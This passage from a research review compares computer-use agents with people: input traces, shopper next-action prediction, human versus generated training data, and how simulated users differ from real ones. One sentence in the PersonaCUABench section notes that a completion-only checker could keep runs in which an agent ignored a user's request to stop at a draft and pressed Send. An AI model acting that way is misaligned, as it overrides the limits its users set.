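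A person's mouse sends the site a continuous stream of positions, but the agents sent only one, at the place they were about to click, so the pointer seemed to jump between targets. When scrolling, Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the target element, which suggests that they worked from the page's code. Claude and Comet scrolled in short bursts, as if checking the screen between them. The students generally scrolled farther and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded the students on both measures.

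Three of the agents pasted text instead of typing it. Claude normally filled in a field without any keystrokes. When instructed to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys.

A classifier using only typing, scrolling and pointer movement could tell the agents from the students and from each other almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.999, but fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task absent from its training data.

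Much of the difference between how people and agents use interfaces has little to do with the model's training. Skyvern's source code shows that it inserts a long text all at once except for the last 20 characters, which it types at 10-millisecond intervals. When a model outputs "click here", the software around it controls whether the pointer glides or jumps, so training the model on more human recordings would not change that.

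Jumping pointers and pasted text interfere with a flight booking only if the website reacts to them. A site that recognises an agent can block it or serve it a version of the page that people never see. Such responses may still be uncommon. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, the controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

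### Predicting a shopper's next action

Another way to compare models with people is to show a model the first part of a real session and ask it to predict what the person did next. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, did this with 230,965 actions from 31,865 Amazon sessions by 3,526 users. The model received a simplified text version of each page and the shopper's earlier actions, and had to predict whether the shopper would click, search or end the session. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed.

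DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models that worked from a prompt alone, was right 11.86% of the time. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on the human sessions. In one version, they added a short explanation written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before each action, so this version combined human actions with generated reasoning.

They repeated the experiment on OPeRA, a smaller collection that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPERA*, gathered from 51 people who shopped on Amazon for four weeks with a recording plug-in in their browser. It has 692 sessions, and a pop-up occasionally asked the shoppers to explain what they had just done. The next-action accuracies were:

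| Model | Amazon sessions | OPeRA |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with a prompt only | 11.86% (DeepSeek-R1) | 21.28% (GPT-4.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 4.25% | 4.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on human actions | 16.67% | 32.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with added reasoning | 17.26% | 35.14% |

Fine-tuning on human data let a small model outperform much larger ones on both sets. In *OPERA*, adding a profile of the shopper's demographics, personality and shopping habits helped less. It did not consistently raise accuracy, and GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate without it (22.06% against 21.51%).

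An accuracy of 17% is hard to judge because neither study measured how well one person can predict another, or whether the same shopper would do the same thing twice. Nobody can reliably predict some actions, such as typos. The models also lacked the product photographs that shoppers were looking at.

Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they used a filter, whereas the prompted models tended to keep their first search, apply filters and then buy something. In one session, the shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the corrected search, but Claude clicked on a product in the results for the misspelled search.

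Models were also bad at predicting that a shopper would give up. About 86% of the Amazon sessions ended without a purchase. In the OPeRA test, shoppers left 40 times in 902 actions. GPT-4.1 predicted 29 departures and DeepSeek-R1 predicted five, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 predicted none. Lu and colleagues suspect the models learned this from benchmarks that reward completing a purchase. Generated demonstrations could plausibly have the same effect when a verifier accepts only successful attempts, although neither study tested this.

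In a follow-up, *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) judge whole sessions instead of single actions. They collected 5,274 sessions with screenshots from a large East Asian marketplace. They object to training a simulator only to match each recorded action, because real sessions contain accidents, such as scrolling too far and immediately back, and because a model can predict individual actions well and still click far too much or too little overall. They first train their simulator, RecVerse, to imitate real sessions, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for matching people's overall mix of actions and the kinds of products they chose.

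Their results are not in the table above because they don't measure next-action accuracy. One measure, the hit rate, is based on whether the simulator interacted with the same items as the real shopper. It was 5.5% for a prompted agent that worked from screenshots, 7.1% for RecVerse after imitation and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. RecVerse also differs in design from the prompted agent, so human data may not explain all of the gain from 5.5% to 7.1%.

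The study also found that some prompted simulators bought more often than real shoppers and others less often. The real shoppers' purchase rate was 13.5%. Two prompted simulators had rates of 64.3% and 31.0%, while two others had rates of 4.5% and 1.6%. Even after training on human sessions, RecVerse had a rate of 4.9%. People who compared its sessions with real ones preferred the real ones 74% of the time.

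### Human-like behaviour and competent behaviour

Whether any of these differences matter depends on what the agent is for. Let $P_H(\tau)$ be the probability that people produce a trajectory $\tau$, and $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the agent does. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory does what the user asked without causing harm, and 0 otherwise. A simulator of people should make the first of these quantities small, and an agent that works for people should make the second large:

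$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_H\,\|\,P_\pi)=\sum_\tau P_H(\tau)\log\frac{P_H(\tau)}{P_\pi(\tau)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\pi}[R(\tau)]$$

The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the agent's behaviour and people's, which is zero when the two are identical. Behaviour cloning on human recordings aims for this match. The second measure is the agent's success rate.

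Imitating people can conflict with completing tasks. A perfect imitation of the Amazon shoppers would leave without buying anything in 86% of sessions, so it would usually fail a user who had asked it to buy something. Tang and colleagues point out that repeatedly comparing products looks like failure in an agent with a task to finish, but a simulator of shoppers has to reproduce it. In other cases imitation would help. The sighted users completed 99% of the Windows tasks, so an agent that copied them perfectly would have done much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 78%.

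Most low-level differences can be ignored if an agent only has to finish a task. The user doesn't care whether the pointer moved smoothly to the button, or whether the agent dragged a file or used a menu. One participant in *A11y-CUA* moved a file through menus in 21 seconds, while two others took 26 seconds to drag it. Typing out a long address wastes a little time, and leaving extra tabs open is untidy but usually harmless.

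Missing corrections are more serious. If the first search for a flight to Denver finds nothing suitable, a person changes the dates or tries a nearby airport. An agent that picks the best of the poor results instead of searching again may book a flight the user didn't want. Exploration also matters, because a button may have moved or a menu may not contain the expected option. Omitting even one step, such as saving a PDF, can have serious consequences.

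The shopping studies show that prompted models tend not to revise a search, but they don't show how often this would cause a task to fail. The models were guessing what a stranger wanted, whereas a working agent has the user's request. Tests that put an agent into an erroneous state and record what it does next measure the effect on tasks more directly.

### Agents as stand-ins for users in product tests

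Some companies and researchers use agents as virtual customers to try out a website before real customers see it. Here even harmless differences can matter, since the purpose is to learn what people would do. (Simulated users who only converse with an agent have separate problems.)

Usability testing, which looks for places where people get stuck, is an easier use for agents. Changing a presentation to PowerPoint's "Gallery" theme took unusually many actions for most of the blind users and about half of the sighted ones, because the themes sit in a scrolling strip with no way to pick one by name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had trouble selecting themes there, so an agent could have pointed a designer to the problem. But an agent could also miss problems that people have, for example by typing a web address and skipping the menus a customer would have to find.

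Simulated shoppers are harder to use for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page by how often each leads to a purchase. The difference is often small. The better version might still win if simulated shoppers bought twice as often as real ones on both versions, but the result could be wrong if their habits favored one version. For example, real Amazon shoppers used filters less than once in every two sessions, so a larger filter panel would make little difference to most of them, but simulated shoppers who filter all the time could make it look like a clear improvement. Simulated shoppers who never leave the shop also can't be used to test a change meant to stop people leaving. Lu and colleagues think such agents could be useful for usability tests and for simulating traffic, but are not yet reliable enough for A/B tests.

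## Whether recorded human demonstrations train better agents

If agents skip corrections that people make, training them on recordings of people might help. It did help in predicting what Amazon shoppers would do next, where a small model trained on human data beat much larger models without it. For agents that complete tasks on a computer, most of the evidence suggests that human recordings do not produce better agents, although nearly every comparison changes several things at once.

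### AgentNet and ProCUA

AgentNet is the largest public collection of human desktop recordings. Annotators ran a recording program on their own computers while doing about 22,600 tasks, 12,000 of them on Windows and the rest on macOS and Ubuntu (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *OpenCUA*). Software then condensed the thousands of small mouse movements and keypresses in each recording into an average of 18.6 steps.

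Jung and colleagues continued training UI-TARS 7B, which already completed 26.3% of OSWorld's tasks, on AgentNet's recorded human demonstrations. After one pass through them, it completed between 8% and 10%. The same model completed 45.0% when trained instead for one pass on ProCUA, NVIDIA's set of 93,000 generated trajectories.

But the pass through AgentNet took about 750 model updates, while the pass through ProCUA took about 4,800. After about 700 updates on ProCUA, UI-TARS scored 27.3%, one point above its starting score. So after similar amounts of training, the human data had seriously harmed the model, while the generated data had had little effect. ProCUA's large gain came from the thousands of further updates that its size allowed.

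Training an agent on any new dataset may lower its score at first. UI-TARS scored only 11.7% early in the ProCUA run. Wei and colleagues saw a similar dip in Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, which fell from 16.8% to 13.1% after training on 300 of ANCHOR's generated trajectories, then reached 20.6% with 1,000. They attributed the dip to a mismatch between the format of the new data and the way the model usually writes its reasoning and actions. But UI-TARS had recovered by 700 updates on ProCUA, while its score on AgentNet had levelled off. A format mismatch is therefore unlikely to fully explain the weaker AgentNet result, unless AgentNet's format was much harder to adapt to.

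Jung and colleagues attribute AgentNet's weaker results to its narrow tasks, which mostly stay within one application, and to crowd workers' errors. The narrow tasks probably explain only a little of the gap, because about 74% of the ProCUA trajectories they profiled also stay within one application. Sampling ProCUA evenly across combinations of applications added only 3.6 points, while the gap between the two datasets is at least 17 points at similar training lengths. Jung and colleagues did not measure how much the workers' errors contributed.

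ProCUA is also much closer than AgentNet to the test, OSWorld. Nearly half of ProCUA's labelled trajectories use the LibreOffice programs, which feature heavily in OSWorld, and some sessions start from OSWorld's own set-up files. Only about 5,000 AgentNet recordings come from Ubuntu, the system that OSWorld mainly runs on, and Wang and colleagues made sure that none overlapped with OSWorld's tasks. Clicks make up about 63% of AgentNet's actions and 41% of ProCUA's, which rely more on the keyboard. Unlike a click, a keyboard shortcut works regardless of where the button is on the screen.

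Nor is ProCUA free of human influence. Each prompt for a new goal included an instruction from AgentNet as a model of style.

### Comparisons that hold more constant

Wei and colleagues tested AgentNet more fairly. They used only recordings from the test's operating system and applications, and trained each model on 1,000 trajectories, either from AgentNet or from a model that worked on goals written in advance.

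Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, came even closer to a controlled test, with web agents. They gave the same instructions to crowd workers and to an agent running on Google's Gemini, collected 2,700 trajectories from each source, and trained the same model on each set.

| Reported by | Model and test | Before training | Human data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | UI-TARS 7B, OSWorld, 700–750 updates | 26.3% | 8–10% | 27.3% |
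| Wei and colleagues | GLM-4.1V-9B, OSWorld | 0.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld | 0.9% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld | 16.8% | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Gupta and colleagues | MolmoWeb, WebVoyager | not given | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | MolmoWeb, Online-Mind2Web | not given | 9.0% | 16.8% |

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, human and generated data were about equally useful, with results never differing by more than three tasks out of 214. Both improved models that could barely do anything, and neither did much for the one that was already fairly competent. Imitation helps a model that starts near zero a lot, but it can overwrite the skills of a model that already has some, which may partly explain what happened to UI-TARS.

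The gap in *MolmoWeb* is much larger. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people take more detours on unfamiliar websites, and the model learns them. The Gemini agent also worked from the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's elements, which probably helped it go straight to the right link.

Some of the generated data's advantage could come from the test setup, which stopped attempts after 30 steps. Human trajectories in the full collection average 20.8 steps and the Gemini agent's average 11.4, so a model that had learned to take as many steps as humans had fewer left to correct mistakes. The pipeline also keeps only the generated trajectories that WebVoyager's judge accepts, which might favour that data on WebVoyager. But the generated data also produced better results on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

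Adding human recordings to a large generated set made little difference. A model trained on 106,000 generated trajectories scored 67.8% on WebVoyager, and one also trained on 28,000 human trajectories scored 68.5%. On Online-Mind2Web, the score fell from 22.0% to 21.4%. A minority of human recordings may also not be enough to make an agent behave more like a person. A model trained only on human data learned to scroll inside one panel of a page as well as the whole page, but the model trained on both kinds of data almost always scrolled the whole page.

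Human demonstrations sometimes train better agents than synthetic ones do. In robot manipulation, *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) reports a matched comparison in which human demonstrations led to 97.7% success and synthetic ones to 56.7%.

### Adding the reasoning that a recording lacks

A recording includes the click that opened a menu but not the person's reason for opening it. Most current agents write out some reasoning before they act, and recordings contain no examples of this. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent on about 27,000 human trajectories as plain pairs of screens and actions, it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks.

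They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. Using one prompt, Claude compares the screenshots from before and after each action and judges whether the action was correct and necessary. Using another, it writes the thoughts that could have led to the action, given the goal and everything so far. Wang and colleagues deliberately let annotators make mistakes. Training skips the wrong actions, much as ANCHOR's step-level filter does, but the reasoning at later steps can refer back to them.

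In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.3% with this reflective reasoning and 11.5% with a shorter style. In another, training on several levels of detail instead of one raised the score from 13.1% to 18.5%. With roughly the same number of human trajectories, training on them directly gave a score of 4.4%, while the full recipe, which also included changes other than the reasoning, gave 18.5%.

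Recordings from other operating systems also helped. The score was 9.8% with 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories and 18.5% with 10,000 from Ubuntu plus 17,000 from Windows and macOS. So the collapse of UI-TARS is unlikely to have happened only because most of AgentNet's recordings are from Windows and macOS.

The approach worked better with larger models and more data. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenCUA-7B scored 26.6%, OpenCUA-32B 34.8% and OpenCUA-72B 45.0%, while the general model that the 72B version was built on scored 5.0%. OpenCUA-72B was also trained on 8,000 generated trajectories, so human data alone does not account for its score. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran OpenCUA-72B in *CUA-Master* and got 59.3%, which shows that scores from different papers can differ by more than the effects discussed here.

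So the best agents trained on human recordings have learned from Claude's reasoning as well as people's clicks. This makes the AgentNet result harder to interpret, because Jung and colleagues do not say whether they trained UI-TARS with the added reasoning. If they left it out, a score of 8–10% would be much less surprising.

### Human situations with a model's choices

PC Agent-E mixes the two sources within a single trajectory. For He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows in one day, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet again supplied the reasoning. At every step of each recording, Claude also proposed nine actions that it might have taken instead. Nobody carried these out. The person's own action always led to the next screen, so the training objective for one recording is to maximise

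$$\sum_t\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{H}\mid h_t^{H})+\sum_{k=1}^{9}\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{(k)}\mid h_t^{H})\right]$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action, $a_t^{(k)}$ is one of Claude's proposals, and the history $h_t^H$ contains only what the person did. The person's actions determine which situations the agent practises in, but nine out of ten actions it copies are Claude's.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on this data and on several alternatives, then tested it on 141 Windows tasks:

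| Training data | Who reached the situations | Who chose the actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings | People | People | 17.2% |
| 3,120 Claude recordings | Claude | Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human and 2,808 Claude recordings | Both, separately | Both, separately | 26.9% |
| 312 human recordings with Claude's alternatives | People | People and Claude | 36.0% |

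The human recordings alone provided only a tenth as many examples as the other sets, so 17.2% is weak evidence about the quality of people's actions. The comparison between 26.2% and 36.0% is more useful because Claude chose all or most of the actions in both cases, but in the 36.0% case it chose them along a route that a person had taken. He and colleagues argue that Claude's errors accumulate when it works alone, whereas a human recording keeps bringing it back to a sensible state. The agent that scored 36.0% also outperformed Claude itself, which scored 32.6%.

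The human routes may have trained better agents because they all succeeded and many of Claude's did not, rather than because people took them. He et al. describe no filtering of Claude's 3,120 recordings, and Claude failed about two-thirds of the test tasks. *WebSTAR* (2025) reports that training directly on unfiltered model runs made student models worse. A pipeline like Microsoft's would have discarded Claude's failures, which might have narrowed the gap.

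The method takes little time. Claude produced its proposals in about three hours, while its own 3,120 attempts took about 900 hours in virtual machines.

But human recordings can have gaps too. When He and colleagues raised the agent's limit from 30 steps to 50, its success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because it kept going after finishing the task and sometimes undid its own work. They attribute this to the length of the recordings, more than 90% of which had 15 steps or fewer, so the agent had seen little of long sessions and how they end.

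### Learning from synthetic experience

EvoCUA, an agent from the Chinese company Meituan, learns mainly from its own attempts at tasks (Xue, Peng and colleagues, *EvoCUA*, 2026). A model writes each task along with a program that checks the result. The agent first trains on about 1,000 demonstrations, then attempts the tasks in virtual machines and trains on its successes, with redundant steps removed.

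It also learns from failures. Xue and colleagues line up a failed attempt with a successful one and find the step where the agent went wrong although the two states were still equivalent. They then build pairs of a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, each consisting of reasoning and an action, and minimise

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid h)}\right)$$

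where $h$ is the history, including the current screen, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. This method, direct preference optimization, makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Some pairs replace the wrong action with the right one. Others begin one step later, after the mistake, and favour stopping to examine the unexpected screen over carrying on regardless.

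EvoCUA-32B scored 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 41.0% for the model it started from. The largest gain, 4.8 points, came from a fuller set of actions, such as holding Shift while clicking, and is unrelated to whether people or models produced the data. The initial demonstrations added 2.6 points, the successes 3.1, the preference pairs 3.2 and a further round of training 1.9. Xue and colleagues also removed tasks that resembled OSWorld's in wording, set-up or checking program, so similarity to the test is less of a worry than with ProCUA.

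They applied the same training to OpenCUA-72B, where the stages added up to 10.7 points. Synthetic practice can therefore improve an agent already trained on human demonstrations. The synthetic training also drew indirectly on human demonstrations, since they named OpenCUA as one of the source models for the initial demonstrations.

More recent work also combines human recordings with generated demonstrations. Yu and colleagues' CUA-Master, with 27 billion parameters, scored 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified. Its tasks are derived from instructional videos on sites such as YouTube. A model reconstructs what the presenter did, breaks it into reusable operations and combines these into new tasks for agents to carry out. *Watch and Learn* (2025) likewise reports gains on OSWorld from 53,000 trajectories recovered from videos of people using computers. Recordings of people can therefore be useful, but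 CUA-Master's score does not measure how much the videos contributed to its improvement.

### What human recordings offer in atypical states

The best argument for human recordings is the situations they contain. AgentNet's annotators worked on their own machines, with their own settings and clutter, and sometimes made mistakes and corrected them. A recording can also show how to complete a task that the teacher model would have failed, as in PC Agent-E.

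Much of this can disappear before training, because people who collect human data also clean it. The crowd workers for *MolmoWeb* could record their best attempt when a page was in an unexpected state, but recordings that failed review had to be revised or redone. PC Agent-E's annotators could discard a recording they disliked or rewrite the task to match what they had done, much as the automated pipelines do.

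Training on human recordings has not made agents reliable in slightly unfamiliar conditions, either. Wang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model on OSWorld's tasks 16 times, with no randomness in how it chose its actions. The starting states differed in little more than details such as the system date, yet the model solved 20.1% of the tasks in a single run and 38.6% in at least one of the 16. Agents also sometimes failed to click Save, an omission Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made in the Windows recordings.

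None of these studies compares how agents trained on matched human and generated data handle atypical states. *MolmoWeb* has the matched data but reports only overall success. Xue and colleagues noticed that EvoCUA was fragile in unusual cases after training on its initial demonstrations, but they give no figures and had no agent trained on human demonstrations to compare it with. He and colleagues scored OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks separately. Their agent correctly gave up on 86.7% of these tasks before training and 63.3% after. However, the untrained model completed only 4.4% of the possible tasks, so it may have given up too easily.

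A proper comparison would use the same instructions, starting states, number of examples and style of reasoning for both kinds of data, then test both agents on expired logins, unexpected dialogs and wrong pages. The agent trained on human recordings could do better on that test, even though human recordings gave worse results in *MolmoWeb*. The detours in these recordings make them worse examples of an ordinary task, but they also show how a person gets back from a wrong page.

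## How simulated requests and users differ from real ones

A language model often plays the user in training pipelines such as FaraGen1.5 and in tests such as tau-bench and OSWorld 2.0. If the simulated user is clearer or more patient than real users, an agent can do well in training and testing without learning to handle them.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 US residents play the customer in tau-bench, a role normally given to a language model. Participants read what the customer wanted, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and typed messages to the agent until they thought the task was finished. They then rated the conversation in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers.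 The agent was GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when simulators did. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models fine-tuned to simulate users or to sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the fine-tuned models' trouble following complex role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

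The true gap could be larger, because GPT-5 screened out human conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers, and some of the rejected participants may have been realistic, difficult customers. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had considered acceptable.

A conversation passes if the shop's or airline's database ends up exactly as the test expects. But the participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. One reason is that the check only gives a pass or fail, so it can't distinguish a botched task from a correct refusal under the company's policy.

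### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of them, $D_1$ to $D_4$, compare how simulators and people behave: their communication style, how they give information, how they express or resolve uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the simulator's value is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score for one measure is

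$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error:

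$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and each $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate with that kind of user. An error of 0.1 means that the two rates differ by 10 percentage points in a typical bin. The last score, $\mathrm{Eval}$, measures how closely the model's survey ratings match people's. The index is the plain average:

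$$\mathrm{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+\mathrm{Eval}\bigr)$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of participants with each other gave 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
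| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

About two-thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style and survey ratings, and only about 4% from the agent's success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much lower index, 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. A low index therefore mostly means that a simulator doesn't write or judge like a person, and the success rate it gives may still be fairly accurate.

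More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 as the agent. All 31 models are older than today's leading ones.

### Four differences in behaviour

GPT-4o's conversations illustrate all four behavioural differences. The difference in style is obvious in a task about returning an air purifier. A participant who was asked for a name and ZIP code typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o wrote a cheerful full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number.

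Simulators also volunteer more information. GPT-4o finished the air purifier task in three turns, and when it confirmed the return it also gave the order number and asked for the refund through PayPal. The participant took eight turns and gave details only when the agent asked. When the agent asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure.

When simulating users, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. In a task about exchanging a luggage set for a red one, a human participant asked once whether this was possible. GPT-4o wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck and was crossing its fingers that the next email address would work. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to simulate users, rarely expressed uncertainty and used words such as "definitely" in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

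People were more likely than simulated users to push back when an agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent looked up a reservation for the wrong route, and the participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer and a reservation turned out to be for the wrong route, it apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. This resembles the behaviour of the simulated shoppers, who rarely gave up and left.

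The numbers for this last difference are the least reliable, because Zhou and colleagues count words across the whole conversation without checking that the agent had just made an error. They count "instead" as a change of strategy, so the participant who wanted the same luggage "just in red instead" would probably count as changing strategy, even though the agent had made no error.

Zhou and colleagues call the overall effect an "easy mode" for agents. An agent that receives every detail at the start doesn't have to work out what is missing, and one whose customer goes along with its mistakes has less need to notice them. But they tested an agent that was already trained, so their results don't show whether training with cooperative simulators makes an agent worse at serving people.

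They also studied only role-played customer service in a text chat. The participants didn't own the air purifier or need the flight, and GPT-5.2 didn't use a screen. Someone watching an agent click through their own bank account might interrupt sooner, or explain less because both can see the page.

People also tend to give information gradually outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, all about trip planning, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two sets were not perfectly matched, because people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

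### Prompting for a more difficult customer

One remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with a new prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
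| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion. The index fell, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with real people. This test used only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work, but developers can't assume that simply asking for a "realistic, impatient user" will make the simulated user more like a real one.

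Fine-tuning hasn't solved the problem either. The four fine-tuned simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2, although at least three of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues suggest training a simulator on one set of human conversations and testing it on other people and tasks.

### Differences between groups of users

Even a simulator that matches the average person can be wrong about particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria do tau-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks based on how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user, with three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%.

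The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

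Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or anything else that differed between the groups. Participants also reported their own dialect, which doesn't show how they type to a customer-service agent. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

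The match for Standard American English speakers also hides errors that cancel out. Their calibration error was 11.7 points, compared with 20.3 for speakers of the other dialect. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, but in only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row would sometimes succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulator.

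The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. With GPT-4o still as the agent, the success rate across all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This gap of about nine points would look like real progress if it separated two agents on a leaderboard.

### The same task in a user's own words

The agents in these two studies only talked and called functions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a browser, although its users are all simulated. Its 74 tasks come from existing benchmarks, 38 on live websites and 36 on replica sites. The model GPT-5.6-terra rewrote each task as four different people might ask for it: an expert, a retired person, a young adult and a working adult with a deadline. The agent received only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions.

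Li and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but did not compare them by training data. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones. Completion averaged 50.4% on the experts' requests and 40.2% on the retired people's. Every model's score fell, by 28% to 45% of its original value.

In 59.9% of the cases in which the score fell, the agent addressed what the user had asked for but still got something wrong. Omissions from the rewritten requests accounted for only 17.1%. In one case, a user wanted a simple dinner from a supermarket's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5.

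In another 11.2% of the cases, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review and the agent correctly stopped there, but the benchmark's checker counted the run as a failure because it required a finished transaction. A verifier written for the original instruction would discard such a run from a training set, and might keep one in which the agent ignored the user's request and pressed Send.

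This breakdown is less certain than the drop itself. Two people checked GPT-5.6-terra's judgements on part of the data, and agreed with it 86% and 88% of the time on whether the agent had met a requirement. After correcting for chance, agreement was much weaker on whether the user had ever stated the requirement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for one person and 0.20 for the other.

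The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. When a requirement names a website, the judge accepts only that website, but the simulated users were told not to name sites that the person they simulated wouldn't know or care about. An agent that found the right answer on another site would lose the point. The retired users also differ from the experts in education, income and time pressure as well as age, so their lower score doesn't show that agents serve older people worse. Li and colleagues warn against applying the group differences to real populations.

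### Vague requests and the ability to ask

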